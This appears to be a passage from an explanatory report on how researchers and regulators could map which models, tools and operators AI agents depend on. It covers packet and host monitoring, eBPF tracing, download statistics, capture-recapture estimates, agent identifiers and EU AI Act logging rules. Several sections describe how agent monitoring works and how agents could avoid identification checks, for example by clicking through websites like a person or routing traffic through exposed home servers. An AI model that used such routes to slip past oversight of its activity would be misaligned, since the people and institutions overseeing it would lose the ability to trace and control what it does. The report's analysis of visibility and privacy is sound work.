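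Researchers can sometimes identify a model from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Canale and Soulis cite a benchmark in which this method reached 97.7% balanced accuracy. The method requires a recording point on the network and classifiers trained for each provider, which is a lot of work for a dependency map.

Data on queries to DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, is broader but cruder. Cloudflare ranks AI services by anonymized queries to its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1. The developer Simon Willison suspected that one such ranking undercounted Gemini, because people also use it on google.com, and a query for that name doesn't show which Google service they want. Query counts are even less suitable for measuring agent activity, since a program can look up an address once and then make thousands of calls.

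### Monitoring the machine itself

The computer that runs an agent records which program opened each connection. Canale and Soulis built a tool for Windows, Agent Detector, that checks these connections every hour against a catalog of 184 entries for AI services. It also looks for installed tools, configuration files and programs that start a command shell.

Agent Detector needs the catalog because agents behave much like other software. For example, a program that installs packages also connects to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested the detector five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. Two simpler rules that looked only at behavior wrongly flagged every program that acted like an agent but contacted a non-AI service. Agent Detector flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs. Canale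 and Soulis acknowledge that the test was too small to rank detectors.

Agent Detector detected an intermittently active agent in about one in three scans. If the scans were independent, eight in a working day would detect it at least once 96% of the time. But hourly scans could always miss an agent that starts just after one scan and finishes before the next.

Well-known products are also easier to find. Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence that Canale and Soulis distinguish, while a short homemade Python agent left two, a connection and a shell. A map built from these scans would still overrepresent commercial agents relative to private ones.

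Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that captures the model calls themselves. It uses eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, so it can copy prompts before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. It records when the agent starts a program, opens a file or connects to another machine.
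3. It builds a family tree of programs, so that anything a program does on the agent's behalf counts as the agent's work.
4. It links a model's reply to actions that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or that contain the same file name, web address or command.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on one server. Over three runs of each task, it was 0.4% for compiling code, 3.4% for studying a code repository and 4.9% for writing code. That is a small drawback for a firm with no tracing, although a test on one server is weak evidence of the slowdown on a busy production system.

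*AgentLoupe* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork in the last step by labeling each new prompt inside the operating system and attaching the same label to the actions that follow.

The booking firm could use a monitor like AgentSight without changing its agent. The monitor might still miss the model's name, because programs often send requests to Ollama on the same machine without encryption, and AgentSight captures text only from encryption functions. Its record of connections would at least show that the booking agent contacted Ollama's port.

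The firm would have to install the eBPF monitor and share the results. The monitor therefore helps firms that neglected to add tracing, but it doesn't give outsiders access to firms that want to keep their agents private.

### What tool providers could add

Agents that run on private models still leave records with the tools they call, so the records of a tool with thousands of customers could reveal many agents that no model provider can see.

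No published study seems to cover tool providers' own call logs. The closest substitute is *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers. It could match only 3,854 of those servers, or 20%, to download counts from two software registries. These counts measure installations instead of calls and leave out private mirrors, cached copies and servers that run remotely.

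Netskope's figures have the opposite gap, because they include only remote MCP servers. Transactions with those servers rose by 375% in ten weeks. The two sources can't be added into a total, because one counts installations and the other counts transactions.

*MCP-Eco* (2026) links MCP servers to the code repositories whose configuration files mention them. Each link shows a possible connection between a named project and a named tool, which download counts can't show. Its documentation warns users to distinguish configured connections from actual use. A developer might have copied the file from a tutorial and never used it.

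### Why download counts aren't usage counts

Consider three invented organizations that download the same model in one month:

| Organization | Downloads | Machines running the model for users | Calls from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software team whose automated tests fetch the model 20 times a day | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Company that downloads it once to an internal mirror and copies it to 500 laptops | 1 | 500 | 50,000 |
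| Booking firm that runs it on one server | 1 | 1 | 3,000,000 |

The testing team accounts for over 99% of the downloads and none of the calls. An outsider who saw only the total of 602 downloads might assume that about 600 people had started using the model.

File formats can also inflate download counts. Hugging Face counts every file downloaded in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, so copying a folder with twelve compressed versions of a model counts as twelve downloads, though Hugging Face says most people take only one file. Its *Hub documentation* also states that the download figures it exports to organizations aren't deduplicated by user.

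*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download history from June 2020 onward, with duplicates removed. This record is much better than the public download figures, but it doesn't show what happens after a download.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Many of those 249 are presumably popular, but a model could also be among them because a common software test downloads it by default.

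Hugging Face's records are more useful for tracing a model's family. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks fine-tuned models through a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, and combines this with downloads, benchmark results and OpenRouter data. The tag could link the booking firm's `trips-v3` to its family only if the firm uploaded its private model to a public site and filled in the tag, and it has little reason to do either.

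### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. If the booking firm kept an AIBOM, the list could include `trips-v3` and the model `trips-v3` came from. It could also include a backup model that the firm almost never calls, which a sample of traces would probably miss.

Filling in the list takes work. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large multinational software organization from June to September 2024. Automatic searches of websites and services such as Hugging Face filled 40% of the fields for models from other developers. Someone would have to find the rest or leave those fields blank.

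*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated AIBOMs automatically from the public pages of Hugging Face models. This method can cover many models quickly, but it can't find a parent model that the developer never disclosed. In *Model Maps* (2026), people build and check models' family trees by hand, which should catch more mistakes but is much slower.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) also points out that AIBOMs describe individual items without connecting them into a graph. It proposes signed statements of an item's origin that leave out trade secrets. The booking firm could then prove which model family `trips-v3` belongs to without revealing its training data. This would be enough to warn the firm about a flaw in the original weights, but the paper says the necessary groundwork is still missing.

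### Announcements and news reports

Public documents can reveal dependencies that produce no model calls, such as investments and contracts for computing power. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) collected these links by hand. By 16 March 2023, their map had 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organizations, connected by 356 dependencies. They use "dark matter" for things that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data.

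In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) automated the work on a much larger scale. They started with 36 model providers, searched Google for news about each one month by month, and used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organizations and other actors and 37,472 relationships, each counted at most once a month. When they checked 50 random relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had a wrong status, and four couldn't be checked.

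About 80% of the relationships on the map appear in only one document, while the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 documents from April 2026 alone. Many other relationships must have had no coverage. A booking firm might announce a deal with an airline, but it is unlikely to announce which model runs its booking agent.

The starting list also affects the result. The 15 best-connected organizations in the main ranking are all among the 36 companies that Cen and colleagues searched for, or their parent companies. Lakhina and colleagues looked for the same warning sign in maps of the internet, where the best-connected nodes were close to the starting points. Google and Nvidia are surely hubs in reality too, but we can't tell from the map how much of their lead comes from the search. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting list skews their rankings.

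Cen and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that coverage is fairly good. In the part of the map about models, relationships are as concentrated as they would be if split equally among 27.6 companies. They take it as a good sign that this number is below 36, the number of companies they started with. But a search that mostly finds relationships involving those 36 companies would also produce a low number, no matter how many others it missed.

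### Asking people

Researchers can use surveys to ask about private models directly. The main difficulty is that people may hide their use of AI or not know which model they depend on. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. A survey sent only to IT managers would miss much of this hidden use.

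An anonymous survey of employees would find more hidden AI use, but an employee who books a trip doesn't know which AI systems the booking firm uses. Even developers often name a product instead of a model. For example, Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which Claude Code led the coding agents with 66%.

Surveys are better suited to finding out how badly a firm would be hurt by losing a supplier, which logs cannot show. An agent might have three substitutes for a tool it calls a thousand times a day and none for a tool it calls once a week. Asking the firm how long it could work without each tool would help a mapmaker distinguish heavy use from dependence.

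### Estimating deployments that nobody listed

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one list of self-hosted deployments has 400 entries, another has 300, and 60 deployments are on both. The first list contains 60 of the 300 deployments on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all deployments, the total must be

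400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different deployments, so the estimate implies that another 1,360 are on neither.

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment any more or less likely to be on the other. Large public services would probably break that assumption, because many kinds of data pick them up. Suppose there are really 400 prominent deployments and 4,000 obscure ones:

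| | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| Obscure | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 4,000 |
| All together | 4,400 | 400 | 300 | 60 | 2,000 |

The combined lists look the same as before, but the estimate is now less than half the true total. Within each group the lists are independent, so estimating each group separately gives the right answer. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains the problem and this remedy. But a mapmaker would need to know which group each deployment belongs to, and size or industry would only be a rough guide.

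*On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that underestimates of this kind are common in public health. Cancer registries are an example. According to *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020), hospital records and death certificates are both more likely to include severe cases. Researchers can use additional lists to model some of this dependence, but part of the model remains impossible to verify.

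If there are also 5,000 private deployments that can't appear on either list because they sit behind firewalls and send no reports, the true total rises to 9,400, but the lists and every estimate based on them stay the same. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests estimating only the members of a population whose chance of being recorded is above some threshold. For agents, that would mean publishing an estimate of "deployments that our sources could plausibly find" and stating that it isn't the total.

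Errors in the lists can push the estimate up or down. If 20 of the 60 shared deployments have different names on the two lists and the mapmaker fails to match them, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Dead entries can also inflate it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from several MCP directories and found that only 49.1% were valid. If half of the first list were dead entries that appear nowhere else, the correct estimate would be 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000.

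Despite these problems, the method has worked reasonably well for the internet. *Beyond Counting* (2016) found 1.2 billion active internet addresses, more than any earlier report except a statistical estimate. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* adapted capture-recapture to estimate how many links each network has, treating each link as an animal and each observation point as another round of catching. Counting AI deployments is harder, partly because two lists may define a deployment differently.

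### Matching records without revealing them

Capture-recapture requires someone to compare the two lists, and companies may not want to show theirs to anyone. Replacing each name with a code wouldn't help much, because there are so few well-known models that anyone could calculate the codes for all of them and look for matches.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the entries that separate lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses it to help organizations spot attackers without sharing their network logs. Each organization enters a list of internet addresses and learns which of its own addresses also appear on enough of the other lists.

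Ten booking firms could do the same with model families instead of addresses. If eight used the same family and the threshold were five, those eight would learn that they shared a widely used model, without having to reveal their other models to each other. The method would fail if each firm entered its own name for a fine-tuned copy, so the firms would first need to agree on family names. The method was designed to detect attacks, and nobody seems to have tried it on a dependency map of agents.

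Other recent proposals make records easier to trust or trace across organizations. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log that names the agent, model and tool for each action, which a `traceparent` header doesn't do. Every entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone changes an entry or deletes one from the middle. The two organizations in the paper's example share only the public keys needed to check signatures. The log can't prove that an organization recorded everything its agents did.

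*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tries to recover each agent's contribution from the final text. Each agent leaves a hidden signal in the words it generates, so nobody has to share logs. The experiments used conversation datasets. The method assumes that every agent cooperates, so it couldn't identify the contribution of the booking firm's agent if the firm didn't add the signal.

Strong privacy protections can also prevent anyone from seeing the whole path. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a Chinese identity system in which one agency logs which agent's reference was handed over and another logs the identity that reference led to. Neither agency alone can connect an agent to a person, but no oversight body can combine the two logs either. Private set intersection avoids part of this conflict because organizations can use it to answer one agreed question, such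 as which models are widely shared, without reconstructing individual paths.

### Drawing the uncertainty on the map

Even after combining all these sources, a mapmaker will know coverage only roughly, so it would be better to publish a range for each supplier's share than a single figure. The ranges should differ by type of node, since an estimate of how many calls to hosted models reach the data is useless for self-hosted models.

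In the invented market with hosted providers A and B and self-hosted family C, suppose the mapmaker can narrow coverage to these ranges:

| | Recorded calls | Possible coverage | Implied calls | Recorded share | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 70–90% | 444–571 | 78% | 31–64% |
| B | 100 | 40–60% | 167–250 | 19% | 11–30% |
| C | 15 | 2–10% | 150–750 | 3% | 15–55% |

A's share is lowest when its number of calls is at its minimum and the numbers for B and C are at their maximum: 444 / (444 + 250 + 750) = 31%. The share is highest in the opposite case.

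These ranges are wide, but they show that A is larger than B. They also put the concentration index between 0.35 and 0.48, so the recorded value of 0.64 must be too high. They don't show that A is the largest supplier, because if A's coverage is 80%, C is larger whenever its coverage is below 3%. Spending the next month checking C's coverage would therefore do more to establish whether A is the market leader than collecting more of A's logs.

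The map should give any operators with no coverage a node of their own, labeled as unobserved. Ecosystem Graphs similarly adds a placeholder when an entry lists a dependency that nobody has documented.

The mapmaker can then calculate how much hidden traffic would change a conclusion. Suppose the best estimate, after correcting for coverage, is 500 calls for A, 200 for B and 300 for C. If another 200 calls are hidden and all go to C, C ties with A. Hidden traffic would then be a sixth of all calls. If that share seems plausible, the map can't support a claim that A leads.

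In a test of what happens when a supplier fails, removing an unobserved node as if it were one company would greatly exaggerate the damage, because the node stands for many firms. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) found a similar problem in maps of trade between firms. A map with 10,000 firms made the economy look more fragile than one with 6.46 million, because each firm on the smaller map accounted for too large a share of the economy. Leaving out small suppliers also made the economy look more fragile.

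*Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs* (2023) calculates how far off an estimate of a firm's importance could be, given the network and the share of data missing. A simpler check would be enough for many maps of agents. The mapmaker could split the unobserved node into many small operators and run the failure test twice, first giving each operator a different model family and then giving them all the same one. If the ten booking firms were the unobserved operators, the failure of a model family would stop one firm in the first test and all ten in the second.

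## Should agents outside the large providers be made visible?

Anyone mapping AI agents without legal powers has to rely on what firms share or accidentally reveal. Governments, cloud companies and tool providers could demand more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how they might do so and what could go wrong. It considers three measures: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, automatic monitoring while the agent works, and logs for later investigation.

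Most of the paper is about deployers, the firms that run an agent or model and serve it to users. A deployer already handles every input and output, so it can add an identifier or keep a log on its own. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through deployers and using a deployer could be more convenient than running a model oneself.

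### Do people still need a deployer?

The most capable models are still closed, but their lead is short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

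Open models may be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, points out that Epoch's index tests models in a simple standard setup, while developers train models to work inside products such as Claude Code.

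A lead keeps people with deployers only if they need the newest abilities. If open-weight models are four months behind, a closed model is necessary only for work that no model could do four months ago, which does not include booking a trip to Oslo. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

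The argument from convenience has held up better. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, so most firms that want it will presumably pay a commercial host, which is also a deployer. But smaller models are easier to run privately, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

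Deployers therefore probably still handle a substantial share of agents' work, but many of them are now hosting companies that run other developers' models. Activity outside deployers could matter even if it is small. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Anyone with enough hardware can run that model without opening an account.

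### Asking the companies that rent out machines

Chan and colleagues suggest using compute providers as a checkpoint for agents that bypass deployers. A large deployment needs many machines, and renting them is often cheaper than buying them. A compute provider that noticed such a deployment and could tell it was running agents might ask the customer to prove it had adopted measures such as logging.

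This would reveal who operates some of the largest private deployments, which model providers and gateways can't see. But proof that a customer keeps logs doesn't show what is in them. The compute provider might still not know which models the agents use or which tools they call, so a map of agents would show the deployment but few of its connections.

The approach would also miss small deployments, which can be important collectively. Suppose the rule applies to customers that rent at least 1,000 GPUs. Ten firms rent 2,000 each, and 10,000 firms rent four each. The rule covers ten firms and a third of the GPUs. The other GPUs could all be running the same model family, and a flaw in it would affect 10,000 firms that the rule doesn't cover.

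Firms with their own hardware would be missing too, however large they are, and so would home users. Leaving out home users matters at least for the exposed Ollama servers, because about as many of those were on home and telecom networks as at the largest cloud companies.

A compute provider also has to find out whether a big customer is running agents, since the same GPUs can train a model or simulate the weather. It could ask the customer, who might lie, or inspect the workload, which is much more intrusive.

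### Tools that admit only identified agents

Tool providers could check the agents that use their services. An agent running on a laptop may be invisible to every compute provider, but it still needs an airline's system to buy a ticket. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could refuse requests from agents that don't identify themselves. A bank, for example, might admit only agents with identifiers from deployers it trusts.

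An identifier could be as simple as a header on a web request. Unlike `traceparent`, it could point to a particular agent and come with an "agent card" that describes the agent's model, tools and the parties responsible for it.

In the Oslo trip, the booking firm could require an identifier with each call to `book_trip` to learn which of the company's agents was calling. If the hotel chain also required identifiers, the booking agent would need a card too, which could list the open-weight model. Without that card, only the booking firm can report that its agent depends on the model.

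But the hotel chain would have to trust the card. A firm could copy an old card and forget to update it when it changed models, or write something false. Chan and colleagues say cryptographic proof may be necessary to establish where an agent comes from. Even accurate cards would remain with the tool providers that received them, so someone would have to collect them to draw a map.

Agents can also avoid the check by using a website as a person would. Legitimate products do this too. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in an ordinary browser. Websites could try to detect such agents or ask for proof that a human is present, but better agents will pass more of these tests, and some may use forged or stolen identity documents. Home internet addresses make detection harder. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could send traffic through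 exposed home servers because websites tend to assume that such traffic comes from people.

Chan and colleagues expect many users to prefer the official programming interface to the website because it is more convenient. That seems likely while the interface is open to everyone, but if it starts to reject some agents, those agents have a strong reason to use the website.

The two approaches cover different deployments:

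| Deployment | Visible to a compute provider? | Visible to a tool provider that requires identifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of agents on rented machines | Yes, if the provider can tell that they are agents | Yes, when they call the tool |
| The booking firm's agent on one rented server | As a small customer, probably below any threshold | Yes, when it calls the tool |
| An agent on a laptop that uses an airline's programming interface | No | Yes |
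| An agent on a laptop that clicks through the airline's website | No | Only if the website detects it |
| An agent on a firm's own machines that works only with internal files | No | No |

### What could go wrong

Chan and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. They argue that because a handful of companies dominate the cloud computing market, monitoring those companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society. The providers could infer sensitive information, governments could demand it, and attackers could steal it if security was poor.

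Monitoring agents threatens privacy more than ordinary monitoring of cloud customers does. If an agent reads a person's mail, pays their bills and books their medical appointments, its log records much of that person's life. Some people run a model privately to avoid creating such a record. If the owner of the machine they rent had to inspect what they ran, they would lose most of the privacy they gained by leaving a model provider.

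A compute provider could protect its customers' privacy by looking only at how many machines they rent. But that number shows almost nothing about dependencies, so anyone mapping them would want the provider to examine more than that.

Requiring identifiers carries a different risk: people without a certified deployer could lose access to useful tools. Suppose an employee uses an agent in Northern Sámi, and the only model that handles the language well is a fine-tuned open-weight model on a university's server. If airlines and hotels accept only agents from a few certified companies, the employee has to use one that works badly in their language. Chan and colleagues also worry that certified deployers might keep excessive logs and that users would find it hard to leave.

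Such a rule could also make the whole system more fragile. Take 100 firms, of which 40 use hosted provider A and the other 60 are split equally among three self-hosted model families. The concentration index is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. Suppose major tools admit only agents from certified deployers, A is the only certified deployer, and 45 of the self-hosting firms switch to it, 15 from each family. The index rises to 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73. The map would be much more complete, but an outage at A would stop the agents of 85 firms instead of 40.

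This objection is the most serious for a dependency map, because one reason to draw the map is to find and reduce shared points of failure. But the objection depends on who can issue identifiers. If the 60 firms could easily get valid identifiers for their own agents, they would have no reason to switch.

Chan and colleagues have no data on how often any of these harms would occur, and they don't advocate adopting their measures immediately. They ask for more research into how the measures would work and how to limit the damage.

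### Milder options

Many of Chan and colleagues' alternatives try to keep private agents usable. Open-source software could let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, and an independent body could certify those identifiers. They compare this to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections common. The comparison suggests that certification could be inexpensive, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address. A similar certificate for an agent would show who controls it, but the owner's statement of which model it runs would remain unverified.

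Voluntary standards would be a cautious way to start, since firms could find out what works before any standard became law. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users wouldn't take part. For anyone mapping agents, voluntary reports would probably have the same bias as optional telemetry.

The law could also reward firms that take part. When deciding how much an operator owed for harm its agent caused, a court could consider whether the operator had followed the standard. This would give private operators a reason to keep records without denying anyone access to a tool.

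Another option is to limit compulsory measures to dangerous tools or large businesses. A laboratory platform that handles pathogens could require identifiers, while a restaurant's booking page would not have to. A duty on large businesses would be especially useful for a dependency map. In the earlier hypothetical market of 900 small firms and 100 large ones, the large firms make 92% of all calls. If the law required only those 100 to report, model A's measured share would be 30%, which is closer to its true share of 33% than the 49% measured through voluntary telemetry.

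The result would be worse for rare suppliers, or for a small booking firm that many large companies depend on. The large companies could name the firm in their reports, but they couldn't say which model it runs.

American financial regulation has a precedent for this kind of duty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Anyone mapping agent activity needs similar totals across model providers and private servers, but would often not need the names of individual users.

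Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting who can see the data and in how much detail. A regulator might receive only monthly totals, with statistical noise added to protect individual records. It might also have to give a compelling reason before seeing anything that identifies a user.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes rules on logging, but they apply only to "high-risk" AI systems and haven't taken effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore probably be high-risk, while the travel agent in the Oslo example probably wouldn't be.

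The Act uses "deployer" more broadly than Chan and colleagues do, to cover any organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, even if it doesn't offer the system to anyone else. A "provider" under the Act is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who receives the information |
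|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Makers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Nobody, under this article |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
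| Article 26(5) | Deployers | Report risks and serious incidents | The system's provider or others in its supply chain, and the authorities |
| Article 26(10) | Police who use AI to identify people from recordings | Report each year on their use of the system | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |

A log can comply with Article 12 without being useful for mapping dependencies. The law's text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't require logs to include the model behind an agent, the organization that runs a tool, or a trace ID that would match another firm's records.

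The duties to keep logs don't require firms to send the logs anywhere. Suppose an employer's hiring agent calls an outside firm's agent to check qualifications, and both systems are high-risk. Each firm would keep its own logs for six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to cooperate when an authority takes action, so an investigator could ask for both sets. But the investigator would have to know the outside firm existed, and might find that the two sets share no ID. Nobody would routinely combine the logs of all employers to see which ones use the same models.

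The Act requires deployers to report serious incidents without being asked. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of certain fundamental rights. The reports could eventually show which systems fail together, but a model that hundreds of firms rely on would not appear in them until it was involved in a serious incident.

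The annual reports on biometric identification are closer to what someone mapping AI deployments needs, because police have to file them even if nothing goes wrong. But they cover only one narrow use of AI and can combine several deployers.

### Why the dates moved

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that certain EU product-safety laws cover.

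The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Europe's main change to these rules in 2026 was therefore to delay them, so even the limited records that the Act requires may not exist for another year or two.

### Does open source escape the rules?

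The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to special transparency duties, such as systems that interact directly with people (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the exemption has "little practical effect".

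The open-source exemption probably wouldn't cover the booking agent either, because it applies only to released systems. The firm built the agent on an open-weight model but never released the agent itself. The agent most likely has no logging duty anyway, because booking hotels isn't high-risk. The narrow definition of high risk therefore leaves far more agents outside the logging rules than the open-source exemption does.

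A separate exemption covers developers of general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation, or information for firms that build on the model, unless the model poses "systemic risk". They still need a copyright policy. The exemption could make it slightly harder to trace a fine-tuned model to its family, but the exempted documents would describe the model, not its users.

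Many downloadable models may not qualify, because a license that restricts use may not count as free and open-source. Epoch AI labels Google's Gemma 4 31B as "restricted use", for example.

### Do the two sides disagree about facts or values?

Security researchers, advocates of open models and regulators disagree less than one might expect. SentinelLABS is worried about thousands of unmanaged servers that depend on a few model families, but it doesn't consider open weights inherently problematic. It calls for monitoring after a model's release, procedures for disclosing flaws, and ways to coordinate a response to misuse, but it doesn't propose a register of everyone who runs a model. It also distinguishes between cloud companies, which can switch off a customer's server, and home networks, where nobody has a contract that allows this.

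Supporters of open models don't necessarily object to measurement. Mozilla.ai complained that gateway data leaves out local use, and it sells a product that counts it. But a firm that uses this kind of product decides what to measure, which is very different from a cloud company inspecting the firm's servers. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition that open source benefits research and innovation, but it is a guide to the law and doesn't argue for or against making agents visible.

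The privacy objections above come from Chan and colleagues, who want more visibility. That makes the objections more credible, since people rarely invent problems with their own proposals. But privacy campaigners might go further and reject some measures that Chan and colleagues would accept with safeguards.

Kolt argues that ordinary monitoring may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale, and that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make them visible. Kolt also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, so this isn't independent support for it.

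European legislators have taken a middle position. They require records where they consider the risk high, but let data protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping them. They also postponed the rules when compliance looked too burdensome.

Part of the disagreement is factual. Nobody knows how much agent activity happens outside deployers, how many firms would switch to a dominant provider if tools demanded identifiers, or how many agents would use the website instead. A trial with a few tool providers could measure the last two fairly cheaply.

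Knowing how much of agents' work runs on private machines wouldn't fully settle whether to make those agents visible. The case for mapping the machines would be weaker if a reliable survey put their share at 2% rather than 40%. But someone who thinks people should be free to run software at home without telling anyone would object to compulsory identification at either figure. Someone mainly worried about attackers might still want it at 2%, since attackers could easily be part of that share.

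Visibility and privacy conflict much less when the goal is to map dependencies than when it is to catch criminals. Investigators need to know who ran a particular agent, but a dependency map mostly requires knowing how many calls go to each model family and which suppliers many firms share. Large businesses could report that information as totals without revealing anyone's prompts, and surveys and private matching could cover some of the smaller firms. Requiring such reports seems justified if the cost is modest. The case for inspecting everyone's rented machines is weak, because inspection would reveal far more about people than about dependencies.

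Home users would then remain mostly invisible, as they are under the AI Act, which imposes none of a deployer's duties on a person who runs an agent for purely private purposes.
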